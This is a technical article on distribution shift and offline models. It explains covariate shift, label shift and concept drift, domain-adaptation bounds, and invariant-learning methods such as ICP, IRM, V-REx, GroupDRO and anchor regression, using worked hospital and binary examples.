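# Distribution shift and offline models: what invariant-learning methods assume and where they fail

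## Models trained once and data that change

Supervised machine learning fits a model to past examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers in new cases. The inputs X might be the words of an email, a patient's laboratory values or the permissions that a phone app requests. The target Y is the answer to predict, such as whether the email is spam, the patient has sepsis or the app is malware. An *offline model* is fitted once, on a stored dataset, and then used without further updates. It works as long as new cases resemble the old ones. As they become less similar, the model still applies the old relationships, and its accuracy falls. Researchers call this problem *distribution shift* or dataset shift.

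Ordinary offline training assumes that the process generating the data stays constant through training, testing and deployment (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026, *The Window Dilemma*). Data that break this assumption are called *non-stationary*. It often helps to divide such data into *environments*, such as one hospital or one month, and treat each as having a single distribution. Lazzaretto's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting invariance to learn under distribution shifts* (2026), points out that when environments are periods of time, neighbouring ones probably have similar distributions, which is useful for learning, but that the time of a change may be unknown and a stable period may contain few records.

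The standard way to train an offline model is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). The analyst picks a family of candidate predictors, for example all linear functions of the inputs, and a loss L that scores each error. Training then looks for the candidate h with the lowest average loss over the n stored examples:

(1/n) · Σ L(Yᵢ, h(Xᵢ))

If old and new cases share one distribution, and the family is not too rich for the amount of data, this average is close to the error h will have on new cases. However, ERM pools the data from all environments, so a record from eight years ago counts as much as one from last week.

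### Which part of the distribution moves

Probability theory offers two ways to split the joint distribution of inputs and target:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a single input whose values cluster around −2 and 2 in the training data and around −1 and 1 later, while the probability of Y at each value of X stays the same. A hospital that begins to receive older patients experiences covariate shift if patients with the same recorded values have the same risk as before.

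*Label shift* uses the other factorization, P(Y)P(X|Y), and assumes that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. It suits problems in which the target causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. Suppose that 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom. If half the population is sick, a person with the symptom is sick with probability 0.9. If only a tenth of the population is sick and the symptom rates stay the same, the probability is 0.5.

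*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X) over time. A supervised model in effect estimates P(Y|X), so *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, ranks concept drift as perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also rank it hardest among the shifts that researchers had tackled. For problems in which the inputs determine the target, they define it as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed. They set aside the case in which both change, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

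Definitions of concept drift vary. Gower-Winter and colleagues include any change in the joint distribution, while Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, include only changes that could not have been foreseen. Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, define it more broadly, as any statistical dependence between the data and "time", which may also stand for a location or a sensor. Under these definitions, covariate shift is one kind of concept drift. From here on, the term means only a change in P(Y|X).

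Drift can also be gradual, recurring, or abrupt, as when a rule changes overnight. Gower-Winter and colleagues give public transport as an example of recurring drift, because its use differs between working days and weekends. Read and Žliobaitė would not count a foreseeable cycle as drift, since hotter summers and colder winters are part of the concept that the model is supposed to learn. Whether P(Y|X) drifts depends partly on what the analyst includes in X. If X includes the day of the week, P(Y|X) is the same on Saturday as on Tuesday, because X already contains the difference. Without the day, the relationship seems to change twice a week.

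### What an outdated model costs

For squared loss, (Y − h(X))², the cost of concept drift has an exact form. Let E₀ stand for averages under the old distribution and E₁ for averages under the new one. The best predictor under squared loss is the average of Y at each value of X. Grant the offline model every advantage, unlimited old data and a family flexible enough to fit them, so that it equals m₀(X) = E₀[Y|X]. The best predictor for the new period is m₁(X) = E₁[Y|X]. The old model's error on a new case splits into two parts:

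Y − m₀(X) = (Y − m₁(X)) + (m₁(X) − m₀(X))

Now square both sides and average over the new distribution. The cross term vanishes, because at every value of X the difference Y − m₁(X) averages to zero. That leaves

E₁[(Y − m₀(X))²] = E₁[(Y − m₁(X))²] + E₁[(m₀(X) − m₁(X))²]

The first term on the right is the irreducible noise of the new period, and no predictor that uses the same inputs can have a lower error. The second term is the error added by using an out-of-date model. It is an average over the new inputs, so a large change at values of X that rarely occur adds little to it.

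Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, build on this identity and work through a case in which the relationship between the inputs and the average of Y stays constant and only the variance of the noise grows. The model's error rises from period to period, but the second term stays zero and the old predictor remains the best one. A rising error therefore does not prove that a model is obsolete. Telling the two terms apart requires an estimate of m₁, which requires labels (known values of Y) from the new period.

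Under pure covariate shift, m₀ and m₁ agree wherever the old data had inputs, so a fully flexible model incurs no extra loss there. A model from a restricted family can. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) shows that for linear regression with squared loss, a change in P(X) alone can move the best model. For example, suppose Y = X² both before and after the shift, and the model is a straight line. The best line has slope 1 when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2.

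A real model learns from finitely many examples, so it also misses m₀. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) bound the error in excess of the best possible by a constant times the sum of a learning error and a drift error. The learning error is the gap between the fitted model and the best predictor for the past data. It shrinks as examples accumulate, and for a linear model with p coefficients and n examples it is roughly of order p/n. The drift error is the gap between the best predictor for the past and the best predictor for the next period, and it does not depend on the number of examples. More past data therefore gives a more exact estimate of m₀ but does not bring m₀ closer to the best predictor for the next period.

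Giving recent examples more weight reduces the drift error but makes estimates less precise. A model trained on only the last 100 of 10,000 records has the statistical precision of 100 records. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025), on forecasting returns, proves that this loss of precision is intrinsic to learning from non-stationary history and remains even with the correct model class and an optimal estimator. Using more data or a more complex model does not always help.

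### A drift that the inputs do not show

For example, suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the old period, P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.1, so the best rule is to predict Y = X, which is right 90% of the time. Then P(Y=1|X=1) falls to 0.3 and nothing else changes. The old rule is now right in 30% of cases with X = 1 and still right in 90% of those with X = 0, or 60% overall. The best new rule always predicts 0, which is right in 70% of cases with X = 1 and 90% of those with X = 0, or 80% overall. Of the 30 percentage points lost, 10 are lost because Y has become harder to predict from X, and 20 because the rule is outdated.

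The squared-loss formula similarly splits the error of a model that outputs the old probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The model's later error is 0.33, of which 0.15 comes from noise and ½ · (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.18 comes from drift.

| | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with X = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Cases in which the old rule predicts 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Cases with Y = 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the old rule | 90% | 60% |
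| Accuracy of the best rule | 90% | 80% |
| Squared error of the old model | 0.09 | 0.33 |

More old data do not help this model, because they only bring its estimate of the probability at X = 1 closer to 0.9, and the correct value is now 0.3. The estimate typically lies about 0.03 away from 0.9 with 100 old cases at X = 1, and about 0.003 away with 10,000. Adding some new labelled cases to the pool has a limited effect, because ERM weighs all cases equally. The pooled rule switches to predicting 0 at X = 1 only when new cases make up more than two thirds of the total there. A hundred new cases are therefore enough only if there are at most 49 old ones, and adding more old records makes the pooled estimate worse.

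Monitoring the inputs does not reveal the change, because P(X) is the same. The model's predictions depend only on X, so their distribution and the model's confidence are also unchanged. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that drift detectors that work without labels can pick up changes in P(X) but miss changes in P(Y|X). Methods that estimate a model's current accuracy without labels have the same limitation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that reweights the old labelled cases until their inputs match the new inputs, then computes accuracy on the reweighted cases. This is valid if P(Y|X) has stayed the same. In the example, the inputs already match, so every weight equals 1 and the method returns 90%. Only someone with the new labels can see that the share of cases with Y = 1 has fallen sharply, from 50% to 20%.

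### A bound on the error in a new domain

How much can one say in advance about error under a new distribution? The best-known answer comes from *domain adaptation*, the study of models trained on one distribution (the source, S) and used on another (the target, T). For two-class problems, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every predictor h in a family H satisfies

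ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The error on the new distribution is at most the error on the old one, plus half of a measure of how far the input distribution has shifted, plus a joint-error term. Using finite samples of inputs adds another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The old error ε_S(h) can be measured from old labelled data, and the distance d(S, T) needs no labels. For any two predictors in H, the set of inputs on which they disagree has a probability under the old input distribution and a probability under the new one. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of predictors, so it reflects only changes in P(X) that could matter to some predictor in H. In practice, one can approximate such a distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse the classifier does, the closer the two distributions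 are.

The joint error is

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

λ is the lowest combined error that any single predictor in H can achieve on the old and new distributions. If λ is large, no predictor in H does well on both, so minimizing error on the old distribution cannot be expected to yield a good predictor for the new one.

In the example with X equal to 0 or 1, let H contain all four possible rules. The old rule has ε_S = 0.1 and the distance is 0. The best joint rule is again Y = X, with an error of 0.1 before and 0.4 after, so λ = 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.6, while the true new error is 0.4. If the relationship had never changed, the old labelled data and the new inputs would be the same, but λ would be 0.2. An analyst without new labels would see identical data in both cases, and so could not determine whether λ is 0.5 or 0.2.

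Later work has refined the term without removing this obstacle. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a bound for weighted votes of many predictors, with a term that likewise compares joint errors on the two domains. It notes that one can neither control nor estimate this term without target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a consistent way to estimate λ when some target labels are available.

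Ben-David and colleagues also give a cruder bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new labelling functions. They expect this difference to be small in practice, which is reasonable for some of their own examples, such as tagging parts of speech in a new genre of text. Under concept drift, however, the difference grows. In the binary example it equals 0.3, and the cruder bound holds with equality: 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4.

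Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found another defect in this difference term. It can take arbitrary values when new inputs fall in a region where the old data had none, because the old P(Y|X) has no definite value there. They replace the term with a comparison between nearby pairs of old and new inputs, which can be estimated from samples. Both the old and new samples need labels, so the method can measure a shift only after the new labels arrive.

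### Why prediction without new labels needs an assumption

A bound describes what can be guaranteed for a given predictor. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even an algorithm that also studies the new inputs cannot do better in general. In its construction, the old inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, all labelled 0, and the new inputs are the even multiples in between. The new labels could be all 0 or all 1, and an algorithm that receives the old labelled cases and the new inputs gets the same data either way. Whatever predictor it returns, its error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

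The distance in the bound barely distinguishes the two sets of inputs. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and so there is no input on which P(Y|X) could differ between them. Covariate shift alone is therefore a weaker assumption than its popularity suggests. It helps when the same inputs recur, or when something guarantees that neighbouring inputs have similar labels. Ben-David, Blitzer, Crammer and Pereira showed in 2006 that a small distance and a small λ together suffice for successful adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues add that neither is enough without the other, even under covariate shift.

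These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that adaptation usually fails. According to the same paper, adaptation works in practice. But when it does, the results imply that the old and new distributions are related in a way that no one could have verified from the available data.

More unlabelled data do not help either. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one and must be reliable for each class separately. Even with unlimited new inputs, two new distributions can be indistinguishable yet require different cut-offs for including a label in the set. A method that uses no labels and is reliable on both must therefore return needlessly large sets on one of them. New labels solve the problem, but the number needed rises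 quickly with the precision required. With equal numbers of labels per class, finding every cut-off to within a tolerance ε takes a number of labels per class proportional to (log K)/ε², where K is the number of classes, so halving the tolerance quadruples the number of labels.

Brock and Nagler call prediction for sequences of data over time "hopeless without further assumptions", because the next distribution may be unrelated to the earlier ones. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, says the same about predicting new labels using only old labelled data and new inputs. Methods differ in what they assume stays fixed. Covariate-shift methods assume P(Y|X) does and reweight the old cases, while label-shift methods assume P(X|Y) does and estimate the new share of each class from the new inputs.

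Each assumption gives a definite but wrong answer in the binary example. Under covariate shift, the unchanged P(X) implies that nothing has changed. Under label shift, P(X=1) must equal 0.1 + 0.8 · P(Y=1), so the observed P(X=1) of 0.5 implies that P(Y=1) is 0.5, when it has dropped to 0.2. Methods based on either assumption would keep the old rule and estimate its accuracy at 90%.

Invariant-learning methods assume only that some features keep their relationship to the target in every environment, including future ones, so the predictor should rely on those features. Lazzaretto observes that observational data generally cannot verify such assumptions, since they concern a distribution that nobody has sampled yet. A model designed to withstand a wider range of shifts may also be less accurate. Training data from several environments make the choice of assumption less arbitrary because they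 show which relationships have changed before, but using them this way assumes that future changes will follow similar patterns.

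## Theory: what invariant methods look for and what they assume

Most invariant-learning methods keep the training data divided into environments and look for relationships that are the same in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another 90% do. Pasture predicts "cow" well in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which is a reason not to rely on it for a cow on a beach. Pooling and shuffling the pictures, as is commonly done, hides this variation.

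A numerical example with the same causal structure as one of theirs shows how the methods differ. Let X₁ be a worker's exposure to dust, Y the loss of lung function that follows, and X₂ the reading of a device that measures this loss. Each number is a deviation from the average:

Y = X₁ + U

X₂ = Y + V

U and V are random errors, independent of each other and of X₁. U has variance 1 everywhere. In hospital A, X₁ and V also have variance 1. In hospital B, exposure varies more and the device is less precise, so X₁ has variance 2 and V has variance 4.

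With squared loss, the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both hospitals. The best prediction from both inputs is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ in hospital A and 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂ in hospital B, where X₂ gets less weight because it is less precise. P(Y|X₁) is the same in both hospitals, but P(Y|X₁, X₂) differs. That difference rules out covariate-shift methods, but invariant methods need only P(Y|X₁) to be stable.

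The aim is to find the most predictive of the invariant predictors, because a stable predictor can still be of little use. For example, a predictor that ignores both inputs and always returns the average loss of lung function is stable across the two hospitals.

### Why the direct causes are the safest inputs

The usual goal is a predictor h whose error is as low as possible in the worst environment:

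min over h of max over e in E_all of Rᵉ(h)

Here Rᵉ(h) is the average loss of h in environment e. E_all contains the training environments and all the others in which the model might have to work, so the solution depends on which environments the analyst includes. Causal approaches build E_all from *interventions*, which are changes to the process that produces a variable. Replacing the device is an intervention on X₂, and a new rule about dust masks is an intervention on X₁. If E_all contains every environment that interventions on the inputs can produce, however extreme, and the process that produces Y from its direct causes does not change, then the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss uses only the direct causes of Y.

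Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove a version of this for squared loss. Write m for the average of Y given its direct causes, and ξ² for the variance of Y around that average, and suppose that both are the same in every environment. The proof has three steps:

1. The predictor m has error ξ² in every environment, so its worst error is ξ².
2. Some environment in E_all makes the other inputs uninformative about Y once the direct causes are known. In the example, the device breaks and displays random numbers. No predictor can have an error below ξ² there.
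3. Every predictor therefore has a worst error of at least ξ², and m attains this minimum.

In the example, m is X₁ and ξ² is 1. ERM with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals gives the predictor 0.71X₁ + 0.29X₂. The error of this pooled predictor is (25 + 4s²)/49, where s² is the variance of V. For a very poor device with s² = 100, the error is 8.7, and it grows without limit as the device gets worse.

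This protection comes with larger errors in hospitals A and B, where the pooled predictor has errors of 0.59 and 0.84 and X₁ alone has an error of 1 in both. The pooled predictor remains more accurate until s² exceeds 6, although the training data contained no value above 4. An analyst who drops X₂ loses information that helps in both known hospitals and in any new one whose device is not much worse. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states that in linear models the causal coefficients never have a lower error than ordinary least squares on the training distribution, and that the gap can be large. Lazzaretto notes that a pooled predictor often has better average accuracy and may be preferable when shifts are mild.

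Features other than direct causes can also be invariant. If every device in every environment had the same precision, and the relationship between X₁ and Y stayed the same, then X₁ and X₂ together would be invariant, and dropping X₂ would needlessly make predictions worse. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) also points out that, depending on which changes are possible, some invariant relationships may predict better than the causal one.

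### Finding features whose relationship to Y is stable

*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, searches among the inputs directly. Its linear version assumes that some set S* of inputs satisfies

Y = μ + Xγ + ε

in every environment, where γ is nonzero only for the inputs in S*. The coefficients must be the same everywhere, and the noise ε must be independent of the inputs in S* and have the same distribution everywhere. The procedure is:

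1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in all environments.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the inputs that appear in all the subsets kept.

With enough patients from hospitals A and B, the test rejects the empty subset, because Y has variance 2 in one hospital and 3 in the other. It also rejects X₂ alone, because the coefficient is 0.67 in A and 0.43 in B, and it rejects the two inputs together. Only X₁ passes, so ICP returns it.

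If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then S* passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever S* passes, the inputs common to all passing subsets must lie inside it. The third step therefore guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, ICP returns no input from outside S*. However, ICP may well return too few inputs. If exposure had varied equally in the two hospitals, Y would have had the same variance in both, the empty subset would have passed, and ICP would have returned no inputs. With a single environment, ICP never returns any inputs, apart from testing errors.

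This caution is more useful for finding causes than for prediction. Lazzaretto describes a variant by Rojas-Carulla and others that instead selects the largest invariant subset, to predict as well as possible. Computation is another limit, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest first using an ordinary regression method to discard irrelevant inputs.

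ICP also needs inputs that are meaningful variables. A photograph consists of many thousands of pixels, and no subset of pixels is "the animal". *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) therefore learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw inputs into new features, together with a classifier w that turns these features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues define Φ as suitable if one and the same w is optimal on top of it in every training environment. This gives an optimization problem with two levels:

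min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: for every training environment e, w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄

The outer level minimizes total error. The inner level rules out any representation that would need different classifiers in different environments. In the example, Φ = X₁ satisfies the constraint because the best multiplier is 1 in both hospitals. Φ = (X₁, X₂) violates it because the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in A but 0.8 and 0.2 in B.

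Solving this problem exactly is difficult, because every candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a practical version, IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if all predictions were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. For the usual convex losses, a gradient of zero means that no such rescaling would reduce the error there. λ sets the weight of the penalty on this gradient relative to accuracy. w is fixed because otherwise one could shrink Φ and enlarge w to match, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction.

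For squared loss, the gradient is −2 times the average of Φ(X)·(Y − Φ(X)). In the hospital example, with Φ = aX₁ + bX₂ and data from hospital A alone, the gradient is zero along a curve of values of a and b, including a = b = 0.5. Requiring it to be zero in hospital B as well leaves only two solutions, X₁ and the constant 0. The constant has a higher error, so with a large λ the method arrives at X₁. More patients from hospital A could not have ruled out the other solutions on the curve.

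### Comparing errors across environments

Two other methods work with the errors Rᵉ alone. *V-REx*, short for variance risk extrapolation, adds a penalty on how much the errors differ:

min over h of Σₑ Rᵉ(h) + β · Var(R¹(h), …, Rᵐ(h))

where m is the number of training environments. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes it in the same terms, as an ERM term plus a weighted variance of the environments' errors. With β = 0 and environments of equal size, it is ERM. A large β can raise the error in the easiest environments, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* considers counter-intuitive but sometimes necessary.

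The reasoning is that differences between training environments may grow later. The pooled predictor's error rises from 0.59 in hospital A to 0.84 in hospital B. If a third hospital differs from B as B differs from A, the extrapolated error is 2 × 0.84 − 0.59, or about 1.08 when calculated from unrounded errors. The pooled predictor would have this same error if s² rose from 4 to 7. Predicting from X₁ alone gives equal errors in A and B, so the same calculation gives no increase, and a heavily weighted V-REx penalty selects X₁. A second form of the method, MM-REx, directly minimizes the worst extrapolated error over weighted sums of the training errors. The weights must add up to 1 and may be negative down to a chosen limit.

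*GroupDRO*, or group distributionally robust optimization, does not extrapolate. It minimizes the largest of the training errors:

min over h of max over g of R^g(h)

The index g runs over groups of training cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, usually formed one group for each combination of a label and an attribute thought to be misleading, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The method requires the group of every training case but not of new cases. Minimizing the largest group error is the same as minimizing the largest error over all possible mixtures of the groups, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors and so never exceeds the largest.

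GroupDRO thus protects against a change in how many cases come from each group, but it does not look for invariant features. For hospitals A and B, it selects 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂, which still depends on the device. Arjovsky and colleagues explain this by showing that, under mild technical conditions, a minimizer of the worst training error is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. Any such weighted average may not favour the invariant predictor.

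Noise in Y also affects the methods differently. In the original example by Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ and U both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while V always has variance 1. The best prediction from X₁ is still X₁, but its error is now 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table lists the weights each method puts on X₁ and X₂ with unlimited data, equally large environments and, for IRM and V-REx, a very heavy penalty.

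| Method | Hospitals A and B: equal noise in Y | Original example: unequal noise in Y |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
| GroupDRO | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| V-REx | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| ICP | selects X₁ | rejects every subset |
| IRM | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

In the second column, V-REx selects X₂, the one input it should have dropped, because predicting from X₂ alone gives an error of exactly 1 in both environments. V-REx does not distinguish an environment that the model fits badly from one that is inherently noisier, a weakness acknowledged in the paper on risk extrapolation. ICP also requires equal noise, but here it rejects every set of inputs, so the violation is visible. IRM compares only the average of Y given the features, so unequal noise does not affect it.

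Under pure covariate shift, V-REx has the advantage over IRM instead. Every input is part of an invariant relationship, so IRM has nothing to remove and should do about as well as ERM. V-REx can still help a model of limited capacity by making it fit rare inputs better.

### Protection against shifts of limited size

ICP and IRM aim at a predictor that withstands arbitrarily large interventions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real shifts are seldom that large, and that full protection is then too expensive. Their method, *anchor regression*, uses a variable A that influences the system and that nothing else in the system influences. This *anchor* can be a label for the hospital, the period or the experimental batch. For a linear predictor Xb, the objective is

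min over b of E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²]

P_A takes the part of a variable that a linear function of A can predict, and Id − P_A takes the rest. If A is a hospital label, P_A(Y − Xb) is the average residual in each hospital. The first term then measures how much residuals vary within each hospital, and the second measures the size of the hospital averages. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary least squares objective. As γ grows, the method puts more weight on removing errors that differ by hospital.

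Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this objective equals the worst-case squared error over all shifts that have the same directions as those A caused in the training data and a squared size up to γ times as large. The analyst can therefore interpret γ as a limit on how much larger future shifts may be than past ones, measured in squared size.

One of their examples has a hidden variable H that affects both the input and the target:

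X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

In the training data A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. Later, an intervention replaces A with a fixed value t. The squared error of the predictor bX is then (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1, which gives the following values:

| Predictor | b | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
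| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Least squares is best for small shifts and the causal coefficient for very large ones. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √5 (about 2.2). The causal coefficient is safe here only because the intervention acts on X. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also examine shifts in H, where the direct causal effect has a larger error than least squares or anchor regression at every shift size they plot.

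Anchor regression also needs an anchor that reveals the relevant change. With a hospital label as the anchor, the second term depends only on differences in averages between hospitals. In the example of hospitals A and B, every variable has the same average in both, so this term is zero for every b and anchor regression returns the ERM solution whatever the value of γ.

### Reweighting the training cases

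*Stable learning* by sample reweighting needs no environment labels. It addresses a different problem, in which an irrelevant input V is correlated with a stable input S. A perfectly specified model with enough data would give V no weight, but a restricted model might use it. For example, if the relationship between Y and S is curved and the model is a straight line, V can stand in for the part of the curve that the line misses. This fails once the correlation between V and S changes.

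The remedy is to give each training case a weight so that the inputs become independent of one another in the weighted data, and then to minimize the weighted error. In principle the weight for a case with inputs x₁, …, x_d is

w(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(x_d) / P(x₁, …, x_d)

In practice, one can search for weights that bring the correlations between inputs close to zero. Suppose S and V are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 80% of cases. Giving the cases where they agree a weight of 0.625 and the others a weight of 2.5 makes S and V independent in the weighted data. Because the weights are unequal, 1,000 weighted cases give only about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. This loss grows with the strength of the original correlation, and if S and V always agree, no weights can remove the correlation.

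Reweighting cases by their inputs cannot change P(Y | all inputs), because cases with the same inputs receive the same weight. The method therefore relies on this distribution being stable and does not help with an input such as the device reading. In hospital A, the best prediction given both inputs is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ before and after reweighting.

### The sufficiency and invariance assumptions

Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, write down the assumption that they find behind most invariant-learning methods. The inputs are a mixture of invariant features X_I and variant features X_V, and X_I has two properties:

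- **Sufficiency:** Y = g(X_I) + ε, where g can be any function and ε is random noise.
- **Invariance:** P^e(Y|X_I) = P^e′(Y|X_I) for all environments e and e′, including those in which the model will later work.

In their example of forecasting influenza cases, temperature is an invariant feature, while hospital records are variant because influenza's share of them differs between seasons.

Sufficiency has content only if ε is noise in a strict sense, unrelated to X_I and to the environment. Otherwise one could call anything that the model misses "noise". Suppose that Z is an unobserved cause of Y, such as a new epidemic. Then

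P^e(Y|X_I) = Σ_z P(Y|X_I, z) · P^e(z|X_I)

The sum can change with the second factor even if the first never changes. For example, at a given temperature, a clinic might be full with probability 0.6 during an epidemic and 0.1 otherwise. If epidemics are present 20% of the time at that temperature, the clinic is full with probability 0.2. If they are present half the time, the probability is 0.35. An unobserved cause makes predictions less accurate, and if its frequency given X_I varies between environments, it also breaks the invariance assumption.

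Individual methods need less than the full assumption. Ahuja and colleagues require only that the mean and variance of Y given the invariant features be the same in every environment. For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues let the variance differ within a finite range. Anchor regression does not need P(Y|X) to be stable, as the example with the hidden variable H shows, but it limits the directions and sizes of the shifts.

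*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and classifies drift by the part of the causal system that changes. This classification helps identify the changes under which an invariant predictor still works. If the distribution of an input changes, or the process that produces an input from its own causes, P(Y | direct causes of Y) stays the same, so a predictor built on the direct causes is unaffected. P(Y | all inputs) may change, as it does when the device loses precision.

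Barboza and colleagues use the term *target drift* for a change in the process that produces Y. Their example is a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect. In the hospital example, a more toxic kind of dust might change the relationship to Y = 2X₁ + U. The predictor X₁, which was optimal in both training hospitals, would then be too low by half for every exposed worker. No comparison of hospitals A and B could have predicted this change, and monitoring the inputs would not detect it if Y affects none of them. A new direct cause of Y has a similar effect. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a tax that begins to influence demand, which previously depended only on price.

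The main limit of invariant learning under concept drift is that it tolerates changes in P(Y | all inputs) only if P(Y | invariant features) stays the same. If P(Y | invariant features) changes too, an invariant predictor becomes outdated just as an ERM model does, so some recent methods combine an invariant part with later adaptation.

### What has to be complete

In practice, these assumptions require that the inputs include the relevant stable variables, that the training environments reveal the unstable relationships, and that each environment supply enough labelled cases. The methods differ in how fully they need each condition to be met.

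| Method | Variables | Environments | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | All direct causes, apart from any that act as unchanging noise | Enough variety to reject every subset that lacks a true cause | Enough in each environment for the tests to detect differences |
| IRM | Stable features that one can compute from the inputs | Enough variety to rule out every unstable representation | Enough to estimate the gradient in each environment |
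| V-REx | As for IRM, with equal noise in Y across environments | The kinds of change to come, though they may be larger later | Enough to estimate each environment's error |
| GroupDRO | No invariant features required | Groups whose mixtures include the future distribution | Enough in the smallest group |
| Anchor regression | Some hidden causes allowed | Anchors that show the directions of future shifts | Enough to estimate how residuals depend on the anchor |
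| Stable learning | All stable causes | One is enough, if every combination of inputs can occur | Enough cases with rare combinations |

Basic ICP assumes that Y shares no hidden causes with its observed causes. Peters and colleagues extend it to some cases where it does by testing only whether Y − Xγ has the same distribution in all environments, but this test is harder to compute. IRM does not require the causes to be separate inputs. They can be mixed with other features, as objects are in an image's pixels, as long as some function of the inputs recovers them.

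These methods require varied environments more than they require many. If hospitals A and B had used identical devices, IRM and V-REx would have had no evidence against X₂, whatever happened to the device later. Two random halves of one dataset also amount to a single environment. Splitting the data by Y, or by something Y influences, is worse because it can create differences that do not exist in the world. Peters and colleagues show that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, a separate intervention on each input is enough for ICP to identify all the direct causes. In some causal structures, a single intervention on the right input is enough.

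For linear IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they differ enough. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With ten inputs, this means more than 19 environments for r = 1 and more than 7 for r = 5. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, including one on coloured images of digits, and they call the theorem pessimistic. Ahuja and colleagues extend the theory to models in which Y is a polynomial of degree p in its causes. The number of environments they require grows with the number of inputs raised to the power p, so ten inputs and a quadratic relationship call for on the order of a hundred environments.

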